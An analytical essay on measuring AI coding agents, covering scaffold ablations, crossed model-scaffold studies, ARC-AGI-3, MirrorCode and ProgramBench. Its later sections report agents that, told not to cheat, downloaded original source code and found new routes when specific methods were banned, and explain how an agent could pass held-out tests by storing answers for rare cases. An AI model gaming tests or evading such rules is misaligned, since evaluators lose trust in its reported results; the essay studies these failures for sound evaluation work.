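Removing one part of a scaffold at a time can give misleading results, even over many runs. Suppose a scaffold prompts the generator to test its own work and also includes an evaluator, and 80% of the resulting applications work. If either check alone can catch most of the bugs, removing one might lower the rate only to 78%, while removing both might lower it to 40%. An engineer who tried each removal separately would conclude that neither check helped much.

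The reverse can happen when two parts work only together. If an evaluator and an agreed list of criteria are each useless without the other, removing either one loses the whole benefit. Adding the two losses would then count that benefit twice.

Researchers can avoid both mistakes by testing every combination of parts, but a scaffold with five removable parts has 32 combinations. Ten builds with each, at $125 to $200 a build, would cost $40,000 to $64,000 for a single prompt. This cost is one reason to run ablations on small tasks, even though the results may not carry over to large applications.

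Training a model in a particular scaffold can cause a different problem, because the model may learn that scaffold's tools and conventions. Its score can then fall in another scaffold either because the new scaffold lacks a useful part or because its tools are unfamiliar to the model, and the score alone won't show which.

Training can also move an ability from the scaffold into the model. Wilson describes a cycle at Anthropic in which staff notice a weakness, add a workaround to the scaffold, train the model to overcome the weakness, and eventually remove the workaround. An ablation at the end of this cycle would show that the workaround has no effect, although it may have helped staff work out what to train.

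### Company scaffolds against simpler ones

If models depended heavily on their makers' scaffolds, they should do clearly worse under other scaffolds. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested this by comparing two models' time horizons across scaffolds. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

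For Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, in which one sub-agent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR then resampled the results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

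METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case the limit had held it back, and the result barely changed. But people normally use Codex and Claude Code interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. GPT-5-Codex may work better in Codex than GPT-5, which METR used. METR had also chosen whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit each model, since early measurements favoured ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

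A newer comparison comes from LibraryDesignBench, introduced in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A library is a collection of code for other programs to use. The agent under test receives a list of required features and designs a library, and three other agents then write programs with it. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 programs to write. Each designer builds every library three times, which reduces the influence of a lucky run.

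Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 45.1% in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and 44.1% in Codex. The page labels these figures "Pass Rate", but they are scores rather than the share of programs that work. Orlanski and colleagues calculate the score by squaring the share of tests a program passes and multiplying the result by a measure of how simple the program is compared with an expert's. A program as simple as the expert's that passes 80% of its tests scores 64, while one that passes every test but is one and a half times the size scores 67.

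Astra's one-point difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals of most other designers extend about a point either way. Claude Fable 5.1 had a much larger difference, scoring 47.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 39.9 in Claude Code, and the two intervals don't overlap. The cost per library and the share of tests passed were almost the same in both scaffolds, but the programs written with the Claude Code libraries were longer or more complicated.

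So a model can do worse in its maker's scaffold than in another, although Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code. Training may still have adapted these models to their makers' scaffolds, but other factors clearly mattered more on some tasks.

### Several models in several scaffolds

A crossed study runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, so researchers can average over scaffolds to compare models and over models to compare scaffolds. Four such studies appeared in 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used a repaired version of the bug-fixing benchmark in which OpenAI had found many broken tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested agents on making software faster. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used a range of command-line tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound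 in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested agents on answering a shop's customers rather than on software tasks.

| Study | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Effect of the model | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 2.7% of the variance | 0.3% of the variance |
| *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* | 3 × 3 | 65 | Up to 12.7 points | Up to 3.3 points |
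| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 | 4 to 10 points | 0 to 8 points |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | 3 × 4 | 15 | Up to 20 points | Up to 27 points |

In the largest study, the choice of task accounted for 32% of the variance in results, far more than the model and scaffold together. But this benchmark has become easy. In Dan and colleagues' main results, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solve over 95% of the tasks, so a better scaffold can raise their scores only slightly.

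The speed-up tasks left more room for scores to differ, and the choice of model still mattered more than the scaffold. GLM beat DeepSeek by 12.7 points, while none of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* rightly adds that this doesn't prove the scaffolds are equal. With 65 tasks, a real difference of three points could easily go undetected.

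At the other extreme, the 27-point swing in the customer-service study is a difference of 4 tasks out of 15, each attempted once. The same scaffold came last with all three models, so the swing is probably not entirely due to chance, but the sample is too small to measure its size precisely.

The biggest difference Vats and Golev found was in token use. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in the Goose scaffold and 50% in OpenCode, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task. They acknowledge that some of this gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. Dan and colleagues also found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. With a fixed budget, a cheaper scaffold allows more attempts, so cost can affect what gets built.

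Eight of Vats and Golev's tasks required the agent to write something new, which is the closest any of these studies comes to building an application. OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts (69%) at these tasks, against 6 of 16 (38%) for each of the other two scaffolds. OpenHands-SDK can hand work to sub-agents, retry, and check results in a separate step, as Rajasekaran's scaffold does. With so few attempts, chance could explain the gap, so the comparison is worth repeating with more tasks.

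Older results suggest that scaffolds once mattered more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on bug-fixing tasks, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. This fits Rajasekaran's view that newer models need less help with a given task. However, the later figures combine two models, and models are likely to solve the easiest tasks in any scaffold. Scaffolds may matter more again on the larger projects that people now attempt with these models.

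### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of lost reasoning

The scaffold made a much larger difference on a puzzle benchmark than in any of these coding studies. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's context management.

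The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that Astra writes, so Astra loses anything it has worked out but not written down, and may have to work it out again. The other scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts the history when it gets too long.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7% with the scaffold that discarded its reasoning and 98.6% with the one that kept it. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, so the gap between scaffolds was about 36 points at the highest setting and over 80 at the low one. Moving from the low setting to the highest added about 45 points when the scaffold discarded the reasoning, but less than one point when it kept it. The scaffold that kept the reasoning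 also cost less at every setting.

The files a coding agent writes preserve much of its progress, and the popular scaffolds all keep some history of the work. The crossed studies therefore compared fairly complete scaffolds with each other, while ARC Prize compared a complete scaffold with one that deliberately omits something. A small difference between OpenCode and Claude Code doesn't mean that an agent could do without what both provide.

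### Model or system

ARC Prize will keep publishing both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold's score compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The other score shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it.

SWE-bench makes a similar distinction. Its full leaderboard accepts any kind of system, but it also has a view that compares models all run in mini-SWE-agent. Without a shared scaffold, readers can't tell whether a new model is better than the last one, because the scaffold has usually changed too.

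Vats and Golev instead recommend measuring the whole system by ranking pairs of model and scaffold, with their costs, because that is what a developer uses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) supports this with figures from the original SWE-Bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in one standard scaffold. A single model's score could vary by more than that between scaffolds.

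That comparison depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose, so neither side can show that its factor matters more in general. Six leading models are bound to score close together, and adding a two-year-old one would make the choice of model look far more important. In the survey of agent design, for example, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised the score in one scaffold from 49.0% to 73.2%. Likewise, including a poor scaffold makes the choice of scaffold look important.

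A better argument for the system view is that no shared scaffold suits all models equally. A ranking in mini-SWE-agent would favour Fable 5.1 on LibraryDesignBench, and a ranking in CORE-Bench's own scaffold put Opus 4.5 below its predecessor. Even the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, which ARC Prize calls provider-neutral, penalises models that keep more of their progress in hidden reasoning than in notes. A low score in a shared scaffold may therefore mean only that the scaffold doesn't suit the model.

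But letting every company choose its own scaffold makes it harder to see why one system does better. In the main results of Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9% in Codex, and the difference could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, has the same problem when it tests how much the scaffold matters. It compares Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex with Claude Code running Opus 4.5, and reports stronger debugging and engineering from the first. Running both models in the same general scaffold would show whether the advantage came from the model.

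## MirrorCode, where agents see some of the tests

Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which every model runs in the same simple scaffold and must rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its source code. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) announced preliminary results on four programs in April on behalf of METR, which also funded the project. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full version in June, with 25 programs and an account of the failures, which companies usually leave out when they announce a finished project.

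### A program the agent can run but not read

All 25 target programs take typed commands and respond with text. Some are small Unix utilities. The larger ones include gotree, which processes diagrams of how species are related; pkl, Apple's language for writing configuration files; and ruff, which checks and reformats Python code.

Epoch AI gives the agent the program's documentation, some example tests, and an oracle, which is a copy of the program that the agent can run but not read.

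The agents that ported Bun had more to work from because they could read the original code file by file and keep its structure. A MirrorCode agent can find out what each command does, but it has to decide how to store the data, which code the commands should share and how to divide the program into parts.

The scaffold adds little to the basic agent loop. It gives the model a command line, a text editor and a tool that runs the visible tests without ending the attempt, and it compacts the history when it gets too long. Unlike Google's scaffold, it has no planners or reviewers. Because the same scaffold has to work for 25 very different programs, it can include little human knowledge about any one of them.

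The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the original source or install third-party libraries. This avoids the dispute over which parts of Cursor's browser came from elsewhere, at least for code the agent could have fetched during the run.

### Exact matches and held-out tests

Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original program's test suite and real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models. To pass a test, the new program must print exactly what the original prints, including any error messages. Epoch AI counts a target as solved only if the new program passes every test.

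This is a strict standard. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 tests, independently of the others, it would pass all of them only about 14% of the time. Real failures are not independent and tend to cluster, because one bug can affect many tests. Even so, a program can be useful long before it counts as solved.

Held-out variants of the visible tests stop an agent from succeeding by storing the answers. A calculator that stored 14 as the answer to 2+3*4 would fail a held-out test of 5+6*7. Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average, so an agent that stored all the visible answers could pass about two thirds of the tests, but its program would never count as a solution.

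Held-out tests catch a stored answer only if at least one of them covers the same behaviour. If Epoch AI chose the held-out tests at random, a behaviour covered by one test would have a 66% chance of appearing only in the visible tests, where an agent could store the answer without being caught. For a behaviour covered by five tests, the chance falls to about 13%. So an agent could get a perfect score with a mostly genuine program that stores answers for a few rare cases. SpecBench, another benchmark, measures how much worse agents do on held-out tests than on visible ones.

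Epoch AI guards against other ways to cheat. An agent could write a short program that passes each command to the original, so Epoch AI scores programs in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. The scoring software also runs outside the agent's environment, which makes it hard to tamper with. As a check, Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded in the current scaffold.

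### The paper's results

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* gives the solve rates from the full paper. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%, GPT-5.5 solved 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Even the unsuccessful programs typically passed at least 90% of their tests.

Clark (2026) quotes results for the individual targets in *Import AI 466*. Of the 25 programs, 17 (68%) had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. The agents struggled most with ruff, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a program for authenticating email. The 68% is higher than Opus 4.7's 56% because it includes every program that any model rebuilt perfectly in any run. Like pass@k, this figure can rise but not fall as researchers add attempts.

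According to Epoch AI, the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. This comparison is better evidence of progress in the models than Carlini's comparison of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because both generations get the same tasks and aids. The newer models may still have seen more of the target programs in training, or may happen to suit the scaffold better.

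Higher spending can't explain all of the improvement either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, but Opus 4.7 cost only a third as much as Opus 4.1. Some of that drop could come from lower prices per token, so the dollar figures don't show whether Opus 4.7 also did less work.

The results for pkl are harder to interpret. In the preliminary results, Opus 4.6 failed to rebuild it with a budget of one billion tokens, which cost about $550. According to Clark's quotation from the full paper, Opus 4.7 succeeded. But the full paper used budgets of more than a billion tokens for the largest programs. If pkl was one of them, both the model and the budget changed. Running Opus 4.6 with the larger budget would show how much the new model contributed.

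The Decoder also says that no model solved any of the largest tasks, which seems to contradict the claim about pkl. Both statements could be true if Epoch AI put pkl in the middle size group, or if the paper counts pkl as successfully rebuilt despite a failed test or two, as it does with gotree.

### Different rules for the leaderboard

Epoch AI also keeps a leaderboard for new models, with different tasks and budgets from those in the paper.

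| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 in the Medium and Large groups |
| Languages for the new program | Six for Small and Medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, with a separate budget for Large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

On the leaderboard, each model attempts 15 programs three times in Go and three times in Ada, for a total of 90 attempts. Its score is its average rate of perfect solutions across the programs. Models have been trained on much less public code in Ada than in Go, so including Ada tests whether they can also do the work in a less familiar language.

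Epoch AI warns readers not to compare these scores with the paper's. The leaderboard omits the ten programs in the Small group, which could change a score considerably. If all targets count equally, Opus 4.7's 56% in the paper corresponds to 14 of 25 programs. If those 14 include all ten small programs, Opus 4.7 solved only four of the other 15, and its score without the small programs would be 27%. The leaderboard's larger token budget would probably raise that score, though its time limit could lower it for slow runs.

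The benchmark's most widely reported run was an attempt at one of the largest programs. It took 19 days, which the time limit would not have allowed, and cost $2,600, with no human intervention. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* cites the run to show how large a budget the benchmark allows, since many other benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 on a task. It doesn't say that the run succeeded, and if The Decoder is right about the largest programs, the run must have failed.

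The 19-day run was longer than the time Carlini's agents worked on the C compiler, and its scaffold was much simpler. But the length of a run is a poor measure of how much an agent does. The 19-day run cost about $137 a day, whereas the 14-hour run that rebuilt gotree cost money at a rate of about $430 a day. The longer run may have spent more of its time waiting for tests or for the model to respond.

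### gotree in 14 hours

The original gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Clark quotes the paper as saying that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt it in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each. Because the rebuild succeeded repeatedly, readers can have more confidence in this result than in Google's operating system result, which may have been the only success among many attempts.

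The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a rarely used command that changes dates on a tree. Strictly speaking, gotree remains unsolved, and it is presumably among the four programs with scores above 99% but no perfect run. Epoch AI calls these versions near-perfect, which seems fair because few users would notice the difference.

Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same task. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as Opus 4.7 took. At $100 an hour, the engineer's work would cost $8,000 to $68,000, so the size of the saving is very uncertain.

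Measuring the human time directly would take a lot of work. Engineers differ in speed, so researchers would want several people to attempt gotree, which is only one of the 25 targets. Five engineers would need 10 to 85 weeks in total. METR spent several researcher-years on an incomplete set of human timings for the much shorter tasks it already uses.

A better estimate would not explain why the task takes a person so long. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter objected that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so an agent can build them one small piece at a time. The figures for gotree are consistent with this, since its 16,000 lines average about 400 for each of its 40 commands, and some of that code must be shared. A person might need weeks because there is so much to write, even if no single command is difficult.

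The objection is less convincing for pkl. Users can combine a programming language's features in many ways, so an agent can't treat each one separately. If Opus 4.7 did rebuild pkl, it can do more than write many small functions. Its failure on ruff suggests that it still has limits, though a score below 100% doesn't show whether it struggled with the architecture or with many small details.

Line counts can also make the targets seem larger than they are. Clark lists qsv_select, which selects and reorders the columns of a table, at 87,000 lines. That is far more code than this task needs, so the figure probably includes the rest of the toolkit that the command belongs to. The number of commands and the range of behaviour in the tests would be better measures of the size of each task.

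### What the memorisation screen can rule out

The target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs of memorisation. The models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of memorisation.

Models rebuilt some programs that passed the screen and failed on some that it flagged. If the screen works reasonably well, this is evidence that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding a program. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation probably doesn't dominate the results but says it can't rule out that it contributed.

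Even if the two groups had similar success rates, memorisation could still be helping the models. In the following invented example, it helps them a great deal, yet they rebuild 60% of the programs in each group.

| | Evidence of memorisation | Passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Easy programs rebuilt | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Hard programs rebuilt | 4 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| All programs rebuilt | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

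The totals don't show the benefit of memorisation because most of the memorised programs are hard. This could easily happen with real programs, since large and popular ones probably have more copies online. Researchers would need to compare programs of similar difficulty, but with only 25 targets they would have few to compare.

A model may also remember how a program is organised without being able to reproduce its code, as Lattner suspected Claude did with LLVM. A screen that detected only reproduced code would miss this, as well as anything the model had learned about the program's behaviour from manuals and online discussions.

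The results in several languages help a little in judging whether memorisation explains a model's success. A model that had memorised gotree's Go code couldn't simply reproduce it in another language, though it could translate the code from memory. Researchers could compare success rates in a program's original language with those in the others, but they would have to account for models writing some languages better than others.

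Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 targets private so that developers can't train their models on those tasks. This protects the tests, but a model could still have seen the underlying program in training if it was already public.

Epoch AI expects the models' abilities to carry over to code they have never seen. A company could check this with its own unpublished command-line tools, using the benchmark's public scaffold and creating tests by running each tool on many inputs and recording what it prints. If models do about as well on several such tools as on public programs of similar difficulty, memorisation probably contributes little. Records of how long the company's engineers took to write the tools would also provide a rough check on the human time estimates, although they would include time spent on design.

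### What the original program supplies

Several of the doubts about the announced projects don't apply to MirrorCode. Nobody corrects the agents during a run, and they can't download a solution or pass by storing the answers to the visible tests. All the models use the same scaffold, so a company can't make its model look better by giving it a more elaborate one.

The agents get an unusually complete description of what to build. gotree's developers have already chosen its commands, decided what each should print and handled the odd cases. If the documentation is unclear, the agents can run gotree to see what it does. The visible tests also show which parts of the program matter for the score, and the agents can check their work against them as often as their budget allows.

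MirrorCode's results support the claim that an agent can turn a precise description and a working example into a large program with no further help. Clark draws a much broader conclusion. He thinks agents may eventually be able to reproduce human industry just by interacting with it, because, he says, MirrorCode's agents rebuilt "an alien software program" purely from its inputs and outputs. But the agents also had documentation and example tests, and the programs probably weren't very alien if the models had seen their source code in training.

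METR had hoped that MirrorCode would supply the longer tasks it needs to measure the time horizons of the strongest models. After the preliminary results came out, a METR researcher said the tasks had turned out to be less representative of those in METR's existing suite. He added that models seemed to have partially saturated the benchmark during its development, meaning they already solved so much of it that it could no longer distinguish well between them. Saturation has probably increased since then, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the leading models.

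*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A high rank on such an index is therefore not enough to predict success at ordinary work. The lack of a precise specification may not be why the models failed, since these tasks differ from MirrorCode's in many ways.

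MirrorCode gives every agent the documentation, the visible tests and the oracle together, so its results can't show how much each one helps. ProgramBench withholds the tests, but it also uses different programs, so comparing the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the tests' effect. Researchers could separate the effects by running MirrorCode's targets with all eight combinations of the three aids, including one with none, where the agent would have only the program's name and a short request. At the price of the 14-hour run, ten attempts at gotree with each combination would cost about $20,000, roughly what Anthropic spent on its C compiler.

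## ProgramBench, where agents see no tests

In May 2026, between MirrorCode's preliminary and full results, researchers from Meta, Stanford and Harvard released *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark that withholds the tests from agents. Nine models tried to rebuild 200 existing programs, and none fully rebuilt any of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 56% of MirrorCode's programs.

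John Yang told Snorkel AI that Carlini's C compiler had been a "meaningful inspiration", and also mentioned Cursor's browser. He wanted to know whether models that can fix bugs in existing software can also build a large application.

### An executable and its documentation

Each task gives the agent a program's executable (its compiled form) and user documentation. The agent must write source code and a build script for a program that behaves the same way. It can use any language and organise the code in any way.

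The agent can use the executable as an oracle by running it on any input. It can't open the file, so it can't use a decompiler to recover something like the source code, and it has no internet access. Yang and colleagues supply images, sound files and other sample inputs that an agent couldn't easily make, but the agent has to write its own text inputs, such as PHP scripts to see how the original PHP interpreter handles them.

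Nearly all the original programs are written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, the smallest has 212, and the largest has 2.7 million. The programs range from a terminal clock to the database SQLite and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, which gives it only a command line. Yang and colleagues chose this scaffold so that differences in scores would reflect the models. Each model attempted each program once, with a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours but no limit on cost.

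### How an agent wrote the tests

Most open-source projects have few tests that run the finished program. Their tests usually check individual functions in the source code, and a program with a different design wouldn't have those functions. Yang and colleagues therefore had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests that check only what the program does when it runs. This agent, unlike the ones under test, could read the original source code.

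One ProgramBench test, for the compression tool zstd, compresses random data and checks that zstd accepts the compressed file. It then changes one byte and checks that zstd reports the damage. The test works whatever language the agent has chosen for its own version.

When the researchers asked only for a comprehensive test suite, the agent wrote about 28 tests per program. It wrote far more when they had it measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, and add tests for the lines that hadn't run. The final benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. About a fifth of the tests come from the projects' own test suites.

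In a sample of 100 programs, these tests covered 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. On 12 projects that already had tests of the finished program, the generated tests covered 62%, compared with 66% for the existing ones. For FFmpeg they covered only 47%, so a rebuilt version could pass every test and still get much of the untested behavior wrong.

Tests can have high coverage and still check very little. A test that enters 2+3*4 into a calculator and checks only that it doesn't crash will run the multiplication code, but it will pass whether the answer is 14 or 20. To catch such tests, Yang and colleagues used a program that flags weak checks, including those that accept either of two outputs or look for fewer than 15 characters of text. The agent then had to revise the flagged tests.

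The researchers also ran the tests on a dummy program that did none of the work. It passed 18.5% of the tests written without the quality checks and 3.7% of those written with them. The researchers then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

The stricter tests lowered the pass rates of four leading models by 20 to 30 percentage points without changing their order. Pass rates on these tests are therefore useful for comparing models, but a 50% pass rate doesn't mean that half of the program works. Using Claude to write the tests may have helped the Claude models slightly, because they might try the same inputs. Tests written by another company's model would show whether this matters.

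### No programs solved, then one

A program counts as solved only if it passes every test. Yang and colleagues also report how often a model passed at least 95% of the tests, which they call almost solving a program.

| Model | Almost solved | Average share of tests passed | Model calls per program | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 51.2% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 52.0% | 260 | $11.38 |
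| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 48.5% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 38.3% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 36.6% | 94 | $1.51 |

The other four models were smaller or cheaper ones, and they did worse on average. None of them almost solved a program.

As on MirrorCode, a nearly correct program can easily miss a perfect score. If a program had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass all of them only about 2% of the time. A program that counts as almost solved can still fail 38 of the 770 tests.

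But the strict standard can't be the main reason the two benchmarks' results differ. Unsuccessful programs on MirrorCode typically passed at least 90% of their tests, whereas Opus 4.7 passed about half on ProgramBench. Even on the 28 programs that Yang and colleagues rate as easy, based on their size and the number of libraries they use, it passed only 74%.

The first success came about a week after the release. Kilian Lieret (2026), one of the two lead authors, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a program at its two highest reasoning settings, "high" and "xhigh", writing one version in C and the other in Python. The Python version can't be a line-by-line copy of the original, because none of the benchmark's programs is written mainly in Python.

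ProgramBench's (2026) official leaderboard of May 11 lists GPT-5.5 at the xhigh setting with 1 of the 200 programs solved (0.5%) and 27 almost solved (13.5%). GPT-5.4 had no programs in the "almost solved" category, but it ran at its default settings, so the reasoning setting may account for some of the improvement. Lieret also found GPT-5.5 significantly better than Opus 4.7 when both used the xhigh setting. Opus 4.7 did better than GPT-5.5 on MirrorCode, so neither benchmark gives a reliable general ranking of the two at rebuilding programs.

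Much stronger models have come out since May, and developers have begun to use the benchmark in their own ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes ProgramBench both as a test of long context and as a test of several agents working together. Yang and colleagues ran single agents because teams hadn't consistently done better on SWE-bench, but they hoped others would use ProgramBench to find out when teams help. But a team's score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard, because the scaffold is different as well as the model.

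### Writing in another language

The source code of all 200 programs is public, so the models may have memorized it. To make memorized code harder to reproduce, Yang and colleagues repeated the benchmark and required the agent to use a different programming language from the original's.

Under the rule, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2% and the others hardly changed. If the models had relied mainly on copying, all their scores should have fallen. The share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%. The researchers suggest that models are poor at choosing the best language for a task, and that the rule pushed some of them towards a language they use better.

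That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4 very well. It had already written 79% of its programs in Python, which was never the original language, so the rule could have forced it to switch languages on at most 21% of the tasks. If the 4.2% is in percentage points and comes only from those tasks, its score on them must have risen by at least 20 points on average. That is possible, but the rule may also have changed how the model approached tasks it would have done in Python anyway.

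The lower scores of the Opus models are also hard to interpret. These models tend to write in Rust and Go, and Opus 4.7 had used Python for only 14% of its programs. The rule may have stopped them from using memorised code, or forced them into a language they handle less well. Repeating the experiment on private programs, which Opus could not have memorised, would help separate these explanations, because any drop in its score would have to come from the language.

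### What the agents did with internet access

In early trials, Yang and colleagues gave the agents internet access and didn't forbid looking up the source code. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project an executable came from and downloaded the code from GitHub. When the researchers banned specific methods, the more capable models found others, such as installing the program through a package manager, which can also download its source code.

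To measure how common this was, the researchers gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges, three from each of three model families, then read the full record of each attempt. An attempt counted as cheating if at least five judges decided that the agent had looked up the source code or submitted a wrapper around the original executable.

The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the violations involved looking up source code. The judges flagged only 1% for GPT-5 mini, but that model may have done too little to have a chance to break the rules. It averaged 15 calls per program in the main experiment.

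These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. In one case, while rebuilding a Rust program called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read local copies of the source code for libraries that handlr uses. Five judges called this cheating, but the other four thought it was legitimate because the agent hadn't seen handlr's own code. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 read a project's published documentation online, which four judges called cheating and five considered legitimate.

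A human panel might well have disagreed about these cases too, since nobody had defined precisely what counted as cheating. Yang and colleagues decided that blocking internet access was simpler than trying to detect every violation. Liu and Han had reached the same conclusion after finding that agents fetched published bug fixes. When a company reports that agents with internet access built a program, an instruction not to copy is weak evidence that the agents did the work themselves.

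### ProgramBench beside MirrorCode

Both benchmarks give the agent an oracle and documentation, but no source code or internet access. The MirrorCode results below are from its full paper, and the ProgramBench results are from the original paper and the May leaderboard.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25, which people checked for fairness | 200, which agents largely prepared |
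| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds on average | None |
| Documentation | Often close to a specification | User documentation, sometimes very thin |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens or more, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours, no cost limit |
| Scaffold | Command line, text editor, a tool for running visible tests, compaction | mini-SWE-agent, with a command line only |
| Scoring | Output must match exactly on every test | Must pass every test, but some check only part of the output |
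| Opus 4.7 | 56% solved | 0% solved, 3% almost solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% solved | 0.5% solved, 13.5% almost solved |

Individual ProgramBench tests can be easier to pass than MirrorCode's. One test for the database DuckDB loads a table of names, asks for those with a value above 150, and checks that the output contains "Bob" and doesn't contain "Alice". A program that got the spacing or column borders wrong could pass this test but would fail in MirrorCode. So the scoring doesn't explain why agents did so much worse on ProgramBench.

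The ProgramBench attempts also cost far less per program. Opus 4.7's attempts at all 200 programs cost about $760 in total, or about $3.80 each, compared with the $251 that Epoch AI reports for its rebuild of gotree.

### Whether the tasks are fair

Soon after ProgramBench came out, Tom Adamczewski, a MirrorCode author, suspected that its creators had elicited the models poorly, set tasks that were unfair or impossible under the constraints, or both. In MirrorCode's preliminary results, Opus 4.6 had rebuilt almost every program up to the size of gotree, and he found it hard to see why the same model couldn't solve even the easiest ProgramBench tasks. He hadn't yet investigated the difference, and he had an interest in defending his own benchmark, but the difference still needs an explanation.

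Other critics focused on the documentation. One downloaded the files for the FFmpeg task and found little more than a short introduction that refers readers to online documentation, which the agent can't access. Critics also objected that the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, so its tests could cover behaviour that an agent without the code would never think to try.

Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that an agent can discover any behaviour in the tests by running the same command on the original program. They compare the executable to a product manager who can tell a developer what the program should do in a given case. They also audited all 200 tasks and found no tests of commands or options missing from the documentation. They identified five programs where a reasonable rebuild might differ in details such as rounding, but found no tests that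 depended on those details.

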